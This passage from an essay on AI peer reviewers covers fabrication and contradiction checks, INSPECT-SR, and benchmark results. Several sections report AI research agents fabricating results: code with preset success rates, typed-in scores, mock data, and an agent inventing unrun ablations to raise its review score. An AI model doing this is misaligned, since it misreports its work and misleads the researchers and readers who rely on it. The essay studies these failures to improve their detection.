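Even contradictions with separate causes tend to occur together, because some authors are careless throughout. The 50 unretracted reports in the study by Cole and colleagues contained 131 contradictions, an average of 2.6 each. If these had been scattered at random, only about 7% of the reports would have had none, but 52% had none and about a quarter had five or more. An honest paper that already has one contradiction is therefore more likely to have another, so the second should count as weaker evidence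 of fabrication than the first.

### INSPECT-SR

Medical researchers have had to solve a similar problem when they combine all the trials of a treatment in a systematic review. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*, present a tool for judging whether a randomised trial, one that assigns treatments by chance, is trustworthy enough to include. They started with 76 possible checks and used expert surveys, votes and a test on 50 existing reviews to narrow them down to 21:

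| Domain | Checks | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Notices after publication | 3 | Retractions and warnings about the trial or the team's other studies |
| Conduct, governance and transparency | 5 | Ethical approval, registration, recruitment, and whether the team had the resources for the methods it describes |
| Text and figures | 2 | Copied text or tables, and manipulated or duplicated figures |
| Results | 11 | Contradictions, impossible numbers and implausible data |

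Six of the eleven checks of results are consistency checks that need only the paper. They look for:

- data that conflict with the rules for who could take part
- mismatches between figures, tables and text
- unexplained changes in the number of participants
- impossible means and variances of whole-number data
- errors in statistical results
- any other contradictions.

Four other checks test whether the group sizes, the participants' characteristics at the start, the number of dropouts and the outcomes are plausible. These require knowledge of the treatment and the disease. The last check compares the paper with other publications about the same trial.

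A "yes" to any check means a possible problem. The user then judges each domain, and finally the whole trial, as raising no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. There is no formula for adding up the answers. A retraction alone is usually enough for serious concerns, while a slip in arithmetic may not matter. The overall judgement should normally be at least as severe as the judgement for the worst domain. Wilkinson and colleagues advise leaving trials with serious concerns out of the review. For trials with some concerns, they suggest checking whether the conclusion changes when those trials are left out. Two people should assess each trial independently and contact its authors about anything unclear.

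Wilkinson and colleagues warn users not to treat INSPECT-SR as a test for fraud, because users generally can't rule out an honest error that ruins a trial. Their earlier paper, *A survey of experts to identify methods to detect problematic studies* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2024), gives examples of such errors, including swapped codes for the treatment and the placebo, a failure of the computer service that assigns patients to groups, and severe errors in the analysis code. In a systematic review, the distinction between fraud and honest error hardly matters, since a false result distorts the conclusion either way.

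They also advise against measuring the tool's accuracy against retractions, because journals' decisions to retract are partly arbitrary. That criticism applies to any likelihood ratio estimated from retracted papers, including the ones above.

One expert in the 2024 survey proposed considering the country where a study took place. The team called this contentious, and the finished tool has no such check. An AI reviewer shouldn't raise its starting probability of fabrication because of the authors' nationality. That would cast suspicion on honest researchers for what others in their country may have done.

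An AI reviewer could adopt INSPECT-SR's three levels of concern and its rule that every judgement needs a written reason. It can't use the whole tool if it has only the manuscript, and the tool covers only randomised trials in health. Wilkinson and colleagues plan a version for journal editors.

### False accusations and false results

In November 2026 a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, reports that many of these errors were the AI's own. Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, looked at a few findings about papers he knew. The first on the list concerned a claim that simulations of galaxies matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps worded generously but had evidence behind it. He had little reason to defend it, since he had co-written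 a paper criticising it.

Torrey checked too few findings to estimate an overall error rate, but even a good checker makes many false claims when it reads thousands of papers. With the precision and average number of claims per paper that Bianchi and colleagues measured, a checker would make about 0.8 false claims per paper. Most would only waste an author's time, but an allegation of fabrication can damage a career even if the accuser withdraws it.

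Accepting false results also does harm, especially in medicine. During the COVID-19 pandemic, systematic reviews suggested that the drug ivermectin greatly reduced deaths. Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* states that some of the trials in those reviews were not authentic, and later high-quality trials found little or no benefit. A study cited by Wilkinson and colleagues identified 847 systematic reviews that included retracted trials. Excluding those trials changed the size of the estimated effect in 16% of the analyses and reversed its direction in about 8%.

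Suppose that falsely accusing an honest author does ten times as much harm as letting a fabricated paper through. An accusation then does more good than harm only if the probability of fabrication is above 10/11, or 91%. Even the rare contradiction, which puts that probability at 38%, falls far short. If the paper reports a drug trial, and letting a fabricated one through would do ten times as much harm as a false accusation, the threshold drops to 1/11, or 9%, and the same contradiction would justify an accusation.

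That result is hard to accept, but the reviewer can ask the authors a factual question, which is better than accusing them or staying silent. A question does little harm to an honest author, and the editor can postpone acceptance until the answer arrives. The threshold for asking can therefore be low, even for a drug trial.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, recommends a similar course in *What to do if you suspect fabricated data*. When a reviewer raises a suspicion, the editor asks the reviewer for evidence, considers a second opinion and gets a reply from the author. If the reply is satisfactory, the editor apologises and the review can continue. Otherwise the editor tells all the authors and contacts their institution. For published papers, COPE tells editors to explain their concerns but not to "make direct accusations".

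Authors also need to be able to check the criticism. In autumn 2026 an anonymous writer had AI agents audit the work of the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman and published a list of problems. Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, points out that the audit was published without data or code, so nobody could check it. Zucman called its promotion a hit job, and in Kelkar's view the dispute achieved nothing. If an AI reviewer attaches the quotations and calculations behind its criticism, authors at least have something specific to answer.

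### What to recommend

The recommendation should depend on whether readers can rely on the results, not on whether the reviewer suspects misconduct. A paper whose main result is wrong shouldn't appear in a journal even if the mistake was honest, and a harmless slip is no reason to reject one.

| Confirmed contradiction | Effect on the recommendation |
|---|---|
| No conclusion depends on it, as with the 500 or 1,000 optimisation steps | None; list it as a correction |
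| A main result depends on it, and data could resolve it | Revision; acceptance depends on the answer |
| The main result cannot be right under any reasonable reading | Rejection of the present version, because the result is unreliable |
| Several serious contradictions with separate causes remain unexplained | No acceptance without the underlying data, and a confidential note to the editor |

The discrepancy between 71.8% and 70.4% belongs in the second row, because the abstract's headline number depends on it. Other cases will be less clear. Among the 263 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed, GPT-5 rated 76 as substantive and the human experts rated 86, but only 62 mistakes were on both lists. The reviewer should therefore give a reason for each grade, so that the editor can overrule it.

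Sometimes the authors don't provide the data. As editor of the journal *Molecular Brain*, Miyakawa asked for the raw data behind 41 manuscripts, mostly because the results looked too good to be true. The authors withdrew 21 of them, and Miyakawa rejected another 19 because the data were incomplete or didn't match the results. Miyakawa suspects that some of the data never existed, but also lists innocent reasons for withdrawing, such as finding it too much work to collect the files or wanting to use the data for another paper. *Can I trust this paper?* adds that protecting participants is a valid reason for withholding data, and treats a refusal without a good reason as a warning sign.

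If privacy prevents clinical trial researchers from publishing their data, they might show it to the editor in confidence. Privacy doesn't prevent the example paper's authors from sharing the number of correct answers in each run. If they still don't provide it, the editor can decline the paper because its main result lacks support, without deciding whether anyone fabricated that result.

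## Testing how well an AI reviewer finds contradictions

Before relying on an AI reviewer, an editor should test it on papers with known errors. Its score depends partly on how the test is designed.

Suppose the authors of the example paper reply that they ran both systems five times and that the 70.4% in Table 3 came from an old draft. In the corrected paper, the new method scores 71.8% in both tables. A tester could now make five versions of it:

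| Version | Change | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean copy | None | False alarms |
| Neutral copy | British spelling instead of American | Whether a harmless edit changes the review |
| Subtle error | 71.6% in Table 3 | Coverage |
| Clear error | 78.1% in Table 3 | Coverage |
| Blatant error | The baseline beats the new method in the conclusion | Coverage |

The tester should decide what counts as a match before reading any reviews. Suppose Tables 2 and 3 give different accuracies for the new method. A criticism that points this out matches the error, but "The ablation is unconvincing" doesn't, even if it concerns the right table. The matching rule can change the result considerably. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI reviewer, developed by the same team, on withdrawn papers and compared its criticisms with the reasons for withdrawal. One paper was withdrawn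 because of a flaw in Lemma 9, and the AI reviewer wrote that the paper didn't convincingly establish Lemma 9, which wasn't a match under a strict rule. Coverage was 16% under the strict rule and 26% under one that accepted similar criticisms.

Somebody also has to check the other errors a reviewer reports, because even good papers contain genuine mistakes. *Not Search, but Scan* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) skips this check in its benchmark of 1,800 questions about 715 papers. It lowers a model's score for every reported error other than the target. A model that finds the target and reports five other errors keeps at most 4% of the score, even if all five are genuine. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 30 out of 100, but the penalty makes it hard to tell how much it missed.

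The tester should report coverage and false alarms separately for each type and severity of error, with the counts. With 45 injected errors of one type, a coverage of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so small differences between reviewers may be due to chance.

### Real errors and injected errors

Real errors make the most realistic test, but undisputed ones are scarce. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 83 recent papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Only 18 of the errors in this benchmark, called SPOT, are mismatches between values in the text, tables and figures. Most of the others are wrong equations or proofs (37) and duplicated images (27). Of ten models available in spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 did best. It found 21.1% of the errors, and 6.1% of the problems it reported matched an acknowledged error.

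Son and colleagues counted a finding as false if it matched no acknowledged error. Their case studies suggested that models rarely found real errors beyond the acknowledged ones. But Bianchi and colleagues later confirmed many mistakes in published papers, so the models' true precision was probably somewhat higher than measured.

Newer systems do much better on part of SPOT. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 29 of SPOT's errors in equations and proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%). Google's tool, which divides a paper into segments and spends more computing time on the difficult ones, found 26 (89.7%). The team compares these results with the original 21.1%, but that figure covers all types of error and comes from a stricter grader. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found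 62.6% within four attempts. The comparison therefore overstates the progress, which is in finding mathematical errors rather than contradictions between reported results.

Injected errors take less work to collect than real ones, and the tester knows exactly where they are. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 alter ICML 2025 papers so that an error undermined a central claim. Each model then searched for its own errors, and the team discarded those it found or judged too easy. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's remained. The final benchmark has 713 altered papers. GPT-5 did best of five models, finding 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten suspicious passages and 19.2% when it could name three. Because the team selected difficult errors, models should find a larger share of ordinary mistakes.

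Models from 2026 also do better on similar tests. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) injected errors into papers from eight fields, and the best system, which ran on GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 found 71. It made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many of the comments that didn't identify a planted error were correct.

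Combining reviewers raises coverage, because they miss different errors. Together, Litvak's systems found 93 of the 100 errors. The other seven were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the paper reported every measure. Consistency checks are poorly suited to these, because a missing sentence doesn't contradict anything. Combining reviews also increases the number of false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of finding the critical one. After ten runs, a person has about 100 issues to check, and the model is expected to have found the critical one once.

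### When the conclusions no longer follow

A reviewer that notices a serious flaw should write a more critical review. Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether automatic reviewers do. They treated a paper as a chain in which a method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support a main claim. They took 133 accepted papers from conferences on AI and language processing, and used GPT-4o-mini to break the chain in one of three places:

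- **The main claim.** The model turned a correlation into a cause, reversed cause and effect, or dropped a condition. In one paper, a system that had beaten certain earlier methods now "outperforms all existing models".
- **A conclusion.** The model added a result that the experiments didn't support. A paper with a 5% gain in accuracy now also claimed a gain of 7%.
- **A result.** The model weakened or reversed a result but left the conclusion alone. In one table, ChatGPT's consistency score fell from 0.907 to 0.807.

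This produced 391 damaged copies. As controls, Dycke and Gurevych made 540 copies with harmless edits, such as different spelling, small language errors or a changed layout. Three researchers examined a sample of 92 altered papers and judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, though they often disagreed about this.

The reviewers were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Phi-4 and two DeepSeek models, prompted with or without a conference's reviewing guidelines, and three specialised systems called TreeReviewer, Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer. For every altered copy, Dycke and Gurevych compared its review with the original paper's on the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score.

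For every reviewer, damaging the logic had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures beyond that of harmless edits. Dycke and Gurevych also divided the difference between the two kinds of edit by the standard deviation for harmless edits, then averaged over the three measures. The largest result was 0.126, for Reviewer2. The method can detect a reviewer that reacts to the flaw, since a simulated reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score reached 1.702, with significant differences on all three measures.

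The neutral copies were essential because harmless edits changed the reviews a great deal. For some reviewers, the reviews of the original and the neutral copy shared only about a quarter of their statements. Without the neutral copies, a tester could have mistaken such random changes for a response to the flaw.

The experiment measured the average change in a whole review, which one correct sentence among many comments might hardly affect, so the reviewers may still have noticed some flaws. The models are also old, and they received only text. But Nguyen and Bagci's test of Claude 5.5 models suggests that scores are still a poor signal, so a tester should grade the contradictions that a reviewer lists.

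### Graded errors in new papers

The November 2026 study by Zubeldia and colleagues comes closest to the design described above. They took 15 astrophysics preprints posted on 22 April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints posted on 15 July, too late to be in the models' training data. They used one clean copy and three altered copies of each paper. Each altered copy contained up to four errors, one each in citations, numbers, mathematics and "general issues", which range from typos to contradictions between sections. Across the three altered copies, each type appeared once as a subtle error, once as a clear one and once as a blatant one. In one blatant numerical error, the text described 40% of a set of models as unacceptable and "the remaining 75%" as acceptable. One astrophysics paper had too little mathematics for its three mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors in total instead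 of 360.

Twelve systems reviewed the papers. Three language models each worked with a one-sentence request for a referee report and with 978 lines of detailed instructions. So did Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could execute programs. The others were the team's own Skepthical and three publicly available reviewers. In each cell below, the first figure is for astrophysics and the second for machine learning, both in per cent:

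| System | Coverage, all errors | Coverage, numbers | Coverage, general issues | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5 / 63.9 | 80.0 / 80.0 | 66.7 / 68.9 | 8.7 / 9.2 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 61.3 / 81.1 | 79.5 / 91.1 | 72.7 / 84.4 | 3.4 / 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7 / 43.9 | 55.8 / 55.6 | 48.8 / 66.7 | 1.0 / 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 53.3 / 72.2 | 79.1 / 84.4 | 58.1 / 68.9 | 5.2 / 11.5 |
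| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9 / 11.1 | 13.3 / 4.4 | 26.7 / 28.9 | 7.0 / 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 37.3 / 51.1 | 57.8 / 57.8 | 35.6 / 57.8 | 5.6 / 22.7 |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 28.8 / 34.4 | 42.2 / 42.2 | 44.4 / 55.6 | 7.4 / 7.4 |
| Claude Code, detailed | 61.0 / 73.3 | 91.1 / 86.7 | 55.6 / 75.6 | 3.5 / 6.8 |
| Skepthical | 70.6 / 76.7 | 80.0 / 91.1 | 82.2 / 84.4 | 2.8 / 4.0 |

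Among the public reviewers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer found 40.7% of the errors in astrophysics, the only field in which it was tested. OpenReviewer-8B and PaperAudit-Bench's detector each found under 3% in both fields.

Claude Code's performance depended heavily on its instructions. With the one-sentence request, it only read the paper and replied. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 longer programs on the astrophysics papers, and its coverage of numerical errors in those papers more than doubled.

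Severity had a less consistent effect. Averaged over the ten stronger systems, coverage of numerical errors in astrophysics rose from 54% for subtle errors to 59% for clear ones and 72% for blatant ones. For general issues, coverage fell from 54% to 41%, then rose to 69%, and machine learning showed the same dip. The subtle general issues were mostly typos and similar errors, which are easy to spot. The clear ones included methods that conflicted with results and references to checks that appeared nowhere else in the paper, which are the errors most similar to fabricated results.

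The false-alarm rate is the share of a system's findings on clean copies that the graders judged clearly false. Ambiguous findings didn't count as false, so the rate probably understates how often an editor would be misled. The counts are also small, with Skepthical's 2.8% coming from three false findings out of 106.

In an additional test, GPT-5.5 received a shorter prompt of 471 words, and its coverage in astrophysics rose to 68.9%, nearly as high as Skepthical's 70.6%. Measuring only coverage would have made the two systems look practically equal, but 17.1% of GPT-5.5's findings on clean copies were false.

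### The Contradiction Benchmark

Teo and colleagues, who work mainly at the company Sakana AI, concentrated on contradictions and graded them by their distance from the paper's main claims. Their Contradiction Benchmark has 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from five AI conferences in 2024 and 2025. They built it in three steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each paper into a network of claims, evidence and methods, with links between those that depend on one another.
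2. The team chose one point in the network at each distance from a main claim. A main claim has distance 0, evidence linked directly to it has distance 1, and so on.
3. A model rewrote the passage behind each chosen point so that it contradicted the paper. Each contradiction went into its own copy.

The team compared three earlier AI reviewers with its own system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4 and reads a paper three times before writing a review. Each system got several attempts at every paper, usually four, and succeeded if any attempt identified the contradiction. The new system found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best. The systems were generally more likely to miss contradictions in minor details further from the main claims.

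Part of the lead came from the underlying model. The earlier reviewers ran on older OpenAI models, and one of them improved considerably when the team switched it to Claude Sonnet 4. The benchmark measures coverage but not false alarms.

The injected contradictions may be easier to find than real ones. Human raters judged that 34% of the 50 injected contradictions they checked didn't fit well with the neighbouring sentences. The system also had much lower coverage on withdrawn papers, 26% even under the looser rule, which is consistent with this. But those papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, for which the system wasn't designed.

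### Ways to get a misleading score

A reviewer with web access may find the original paper online and compare it with the altered copy. Teo and colleagues warn of this and ran their own system without web search. Zubeldia and colleagues used a Claude Code setup that could access the preprint server, and the logs of their astrophysics runs show that it never retrieved a paper, but turning off web access is safer than checking logs afterwards. A model may also have memorized the original during training, which is a good reason to use new papers, as Zubeldia and colleagues did.

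A model may also find its own injected errors more easily, as GPT-5 did on PaperAudit-Bench. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which injected the machine-learning errors for Zubeldia and colleagues, found fewer of them than either GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The filter in FLAWS puts the injecting model at a disadvantage by removing errors that model can find, so Xi and colleagues left same-model results out of their ranking. The simplest precaution is to have people, or models that aren't being tested, write the errors.

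The grader can be wrong as well. Teo and colleagues used o3 to decide whether a review had identified the contradiction. On unaltered papers, it correctly answered "no" 99.9% of the time, but it recognised only 86.8% of the correct detections. If that rate held for all the papers, a measured coverage of 70% would correspond to a true coverage of about 81%:

0.70 / 0.868 = 0.81

Zubeldia and colleagues used three models from different companies as graders and found no sign that the models favoured AI reviewers from their own company. For one paper, a team member graded the reviews without knowing the models' verdicts. The team member agreed with the models on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the models had given credit that the team member refused.

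Grading false alarms is harder because there is no list of correct answers. The three models' verdicts correlated at 0.90 or higher on whether a review had found an injected error, but only at 0.32 to 0.58 on whether a general issue in a clean paper was a false alarm. No person checked the false-alarm verdicts, so the false-alarm rates in the table are less reliable than the coverage figures.

### Why a high score may not apply to fabrication

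An injected error conflicts with true results elsewhere in the paper. When the tester changes 71.8% to 78.1% in Table 3 of the example paper, Table 2 still contains the real result. But the authors could have invented a spreadsheet of right and wrong answers without ever running the new method. If they calculated both tables from it, the tables would agree, and the reviewer would have no true number to compare them with.

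As a hypothetical example, take a reviewer that finds 80% of injected contradictions and wrongly reports one in 5% of clean papers. It reviews 100 papers with fabricated results. Assume that each contains at most one contradiction, and that these are as easy to find as the injected ones. The number of papers it flags then depends on how many contradict themselves:

| Fabricated papers with a contradiction | Flagged for a real contradiction | Flagged by a false alarm | Total flagged |
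|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 66 | 1 | 67 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The reviewer scores 80% on injected errors in every row. In the last row, it flags 5% of both fabricated and honest papers, so its reports don't help tell the two apart.

The first row uses the share among trial reports retracted for misconduct in Cole and colleagues' study, 19 of 23. That is probably too optimistic for fabricated papers in general, because somebody had already caught these papers, perhaps partly through their contradictions. The contradictions also may not have involved the fabricated results.

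A direct test of fabrication detection would need papers for which the tester knows how the results were produced. The tester could use papers by AI agents, for which complete logs exist, and give the reviewer only the manuscripts. The tester could start with Alfaqeeh and colleagues' hand-labelled claims and use a tool such as FabScore to help label more. The tester would then report coverage separately for fabricated results that contradict another part of the paper and for those that don't. None of the benchmarks described here does this.

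## Why a consistent paper can still be fabricated

The example paper's authors could invent its results just by filling a spreadsheet with ones and zeros until the new method has 897 correct answers out of 1,250 and the baseline has 781. A few formulas would then produce the paper's accuracies of 71.8% and 62.5% and its relative improvement of 14.9%.

The abstract, tables and figures agree because they all take their values from this one file. The accuracies also pass the test for possible values, because they are averages of whole numbers. The numbers in an honest paper would agree for the same reason, since they too come from one file of results. Agreement is evidence that the numbers have a common source, but that source could be an experiment or data that somebody made up.

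A more capable AI reviewer would still have this limit. If two teams submit the same manuscript, word for word, and only one of them ran the experiment, a reviewer that has only the manuscript gets identical inputs. Any difference in how it treats the two papers would be due to chance. Checking for contradictions can expose at most the fabricated papers that contain one.

A well-informed reader may notice that a fabricated paper's effects are too large or its results too tidy. The reader does this by comparing the paper with outside knowledge, such as how noisy similar experiments usually are, so it isn't a consistency check within the paper. The comparison is still worth making, but it can lead readers to suspect honest papers, because honest results can be surprising too.

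The available measurements fit the argument. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) summarises a test by Luo and colleagues on hidden methodological failures in research by AI systems, using a balanced set of cases. Audits of the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, compared with 81.5% for audits that also used files from the research process. Methodological failures aren't the same as fabricated results, though, and Luo and colleagues had induced some of the failures themselves. In *BadScientist* (2025), AI reviewers given only the text told invented papers from real ones with 45% to 67% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

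### Three routes to a consistent false result

A false number can agree with the rest of a paper for at least three reasons:

| Route | What the authors' files contain | How the example paper could get its 71.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Invented values | No run at all | Somebody typed the answers into a spreadsheet |
| Preset or simulated output | A program that runs but skips the experiment | A script marks each answer as correct with a probability of 72% |
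| Wrong run | A real result for something else | The method scored 71.8% on an easier set of questions |

Invented values and preset output are fabricated results, while a number from the wrong run is misattributed.

Preset output, where the code produces results that were chosen in advance, is the least obvious of these. Chen and colleagues describe an Agents4Science paper that reports a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% for its method. The paper defines success as completing a task within a limited number of steps, but the code starts from a fixed success rate of 0.85 and adds random variation, without counting any completed tasks. The paper copies the output correctly, and the random variation makes the spread believable. In another case, the code contained typed-in scores next to the comment "For demonstration, creating synthetic data", while the paper reported an improvement on real data.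 Anyone who opened the file would see the problem at once, but a human co-author who read only the paper could sincerely believe the result.

Recalculation can occasionally catch preset output, because a success rate drawn at random may not correspond to a whole number of successes. But this test only works if the paper reports the number of attempts and gives the rate to enough decimal places.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an agent's paper that reports a number from the wrong place. It states that one of its systems "obtains" 0.1000, a value that occurs 24 times in the agent's files. However, the closest match is a configuration setting, and the human annotators found no result that supported the sentence. The paper could repeat 0.1000 in the abstract, a table and the conclusion without contradicting itself.

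Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a related case in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each data set. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Each score was real, but a reader would take it for a typical result.

Rerunning the code exposes only some of these problems. If the program outputs a preset value, a rerun gives about the same result and so seems to confirm it. Someone has to read the code to discover that it contains no experiment.

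### How FabScore looks for fabrications

Chen and colleagues' tool FabScore checks papers written by AI against the code that came with them. It works in four stages:

1. **Result extraction.** A coding agent lists the numerical results in the paper's tables and results sections, along with the figure labels. Each one counts as a claim.
2. **Static analysis.** The agent compares each claim with the code and any stored logs, without running anything. It can settle clear cases here.
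3. **Code execution.** The agent runs the experiments behind the claims that are still open.
4. **Verdict generation.** The agent gives each claim one of six verdicts.

Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 papers and obtained verdicts on 6,978 claims:

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, the logs or a new run supports the claim | 50.0% |
| No code files, or insufficient evidence (two verdicts) | The relevant code is missing, or there is too little to decide | 28.8% together |
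| Data fabrication | The paper describes different input data from the data in the code | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The paper describes a different procedure from the one in the code | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The reported result differs from the logs or from a new run | 3.0% |

The three kinds of fabrication add up to 21.2% of the claims. A claim that fits more than one kind counts under the earliest stage of the experiment, in the order data, procedure, result.

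The papers came from three automatic research systems and from Agents4Science, where human co-authors could help:

| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Undecided | Fabricated | Papers with any fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
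| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

FARS, the newest system, did far better than the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that better models and a more elaborate design may explain this.

The accepted conference papers also appear to contain much less fabrication than the rejected ones, but FabScore reached no decision on more than two thirds of their claims. Among the claims it decided, 37% of those in accepted papers and 64% of those in rejected papers were fabricated. A team can therefore lower its measured fabrication rate by leaving out part of its code.

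### How far to trust the 21.2%

Six AI researchers checked FabScore's findings in 30 of the papers, with two judging each finding. They confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%. Nobody has measured what share of fabrications FabScore finds.

The coverage may be fairly low. The 144 findings came from a version of FabScore that runs on Claude Code. A version that runs on OpenAI's Codex reported 337 fabrications in the same 30 papers, and the experts confirmed 270 of them. If both versions split the papers into claims in the same way, the Claude version found at most 142 of those 270, or 53%. Chen and colleagues still chose the Claude version for the full study because the Codex version had a precision of only 80.1%.

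FabScore also uses "fabrication" very broadly, for any discrepancy between a paper and its code or between the reported results and those the code produces. This includes incorrect formulas, which account for 24.0% of the experiment fabrications, and ordinary programming bugs, which account for 3.5%. Two groups clearly count as fabricated results in the narrower sense too:

- simulated or typed-in values that replace part of an experiment (44.6% of 1,174 experiment fabrications)
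- mock data that replaces the real data described in the paper (64.6% of 99 data fabrications).

Together these account for about 590 claims, or 8.4% of the total. The true share of fabricated results could be higher, because there were also 206 result fabrications. Most of those conflict with the stored logs, and some are probably misattributed numbers.

Recalculation could expose very few of the result fabrications. A language model sorted them by main cause and put only 2.9%, about six claims, under "mathematically impossible value". Each claim received only one cause, so others may also have conflicted with the rest of the paper.

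### What AI reviewers caught in the same papers

The three AI reviewers at Agents4Science were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. FabScore detected fabrications in 38 of the 54 papers, and Chen and colleagues checked whether the reviews had raised concerns about the same claims:

| Type | Detected by FabScore | Also flagged in an AI review | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 27 | 14 | 51.9% |
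| Experiment | 883 | 90 | 10.2% |
| Result | 117 | 38 | 32.5% |
| All | 1,027 | 142 | 13.8% |

The 142 flagged claims came from 49 reviews. In 31 of those reviews (63.3%), the reviewer caught the fabrication through contradictions within the paper, and in 2 (4.1%) through mismatches with the code. In the other 16, the reviewer pointed to implausible mathematics or a lack of quantitative evidence. So when these reviewers caught a fabrication, they usually did it with a consistency check.

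The study doesn't show that the other 86% of the fabrications were consistent with the rest of their papers. AI reviewers often miss contradictions that testers inject, and they presumably missed some here too. Nobody counted how many of the 1,027 claims contradicted something else in the paper, so we can't tell how many of the 86% were consistent and how many were contradictions the reviewers missed.

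The claims also aren't independent. Each affected paper has 27 on average, and one script with typed-in values can fill a whole table. If a review doubts such a table in a single sentence, the share of claims flagged depends heavily on whether that sentence counts for one number or all of them. A Claude model made these decisions, and the human experts checked only FabScore's own findings.

Mock data may be easier to notice than a faked procedure because it can leave traces in the text, such as a data set that nobody has heard of. A score typed directly into the code can be seen only there. But there were only 27 data fabrications, so one or two papers could account for much of the difference.

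Chen and colleagues take the rarity of code mismatches as a sign that AI reviewers rely on superficial analysis of the text. That seems a little unfair, because Bianchi and colleagues, who organised the conference, say the reviewers scored papers against conference guidelines but mention no step in which the reviewers examined or ran code. AI reviewers can use code when they have it. One of the scientists who rated reviews for Kim and colleagues credited an AI reviewer with spotting a problem in the raw code that, if real, nobody could have found from the manuscript.

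The three reviewing models date from 2025, and newer ones find many more injected contradictions. Repeating the comparison today would probably give a figure above 13.8%, but a reviewer with only the text still couldn't see what the code does. According to *FARS* (2026), current automated reviewers are not designed to detect unverifiable results or methods that differ from the code, so the FARS system's developers hired human experts and audited the source files to check their own papers.

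### Ablations invented to please a reviewer

A reviewer's feedback can itself cause fabrication. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* describes a system in which AI reviewers commented on drafts and a writing agent revised them. When a reviewer complained that the ablation studies were insufficient, the agent often added results from ablations that nobody had run, and the review score then went up. The paper warns that reviewers "have no reliable means to detect it", and that a human author would have to check the result files to find out which results were real.

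An invented ablation is easy to keep consistent because little else in the paper depends on it. Suppose a reviewer of the example paper asks how the method works with a smaller language model, and the next version has a new row in Table 3 with an accuracy of 66.4%. No other sentence mentions the smaller model, so the claim list contains nothing to compare the new result with. The test for possible values can't fail either, because with 1,250 answers every percentage with one decimal place is possible.

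The developers told the agent not to invent data and gave it a structured summary of the real experimental results, with a description of each setting. The summary was particularly important, but the agent still invented some experiments.

Review scores did not protect against fabrication. For one of the three research projects, the developers chose a paper that scored 6 over others that scored 6.25 and 6.50, after finding more invented numbers and claims in the higher-scoring papers. These are only a few papers from one system, and the reviewers that commented on the drafts ran on GPT-4o, an old model. But a newer reviewer would have the same difficulty detecting a made-up row in an ablation table. A reviewer that asks for an additional experiment should also ask for the result file.

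### The MIT paper on AI and materials discovery

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a preprint about a large, unnamed US company. The company had supposedly given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists, who then discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and developed 17% more product prototypes. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work, and a witness cited it in testimony to Congress.

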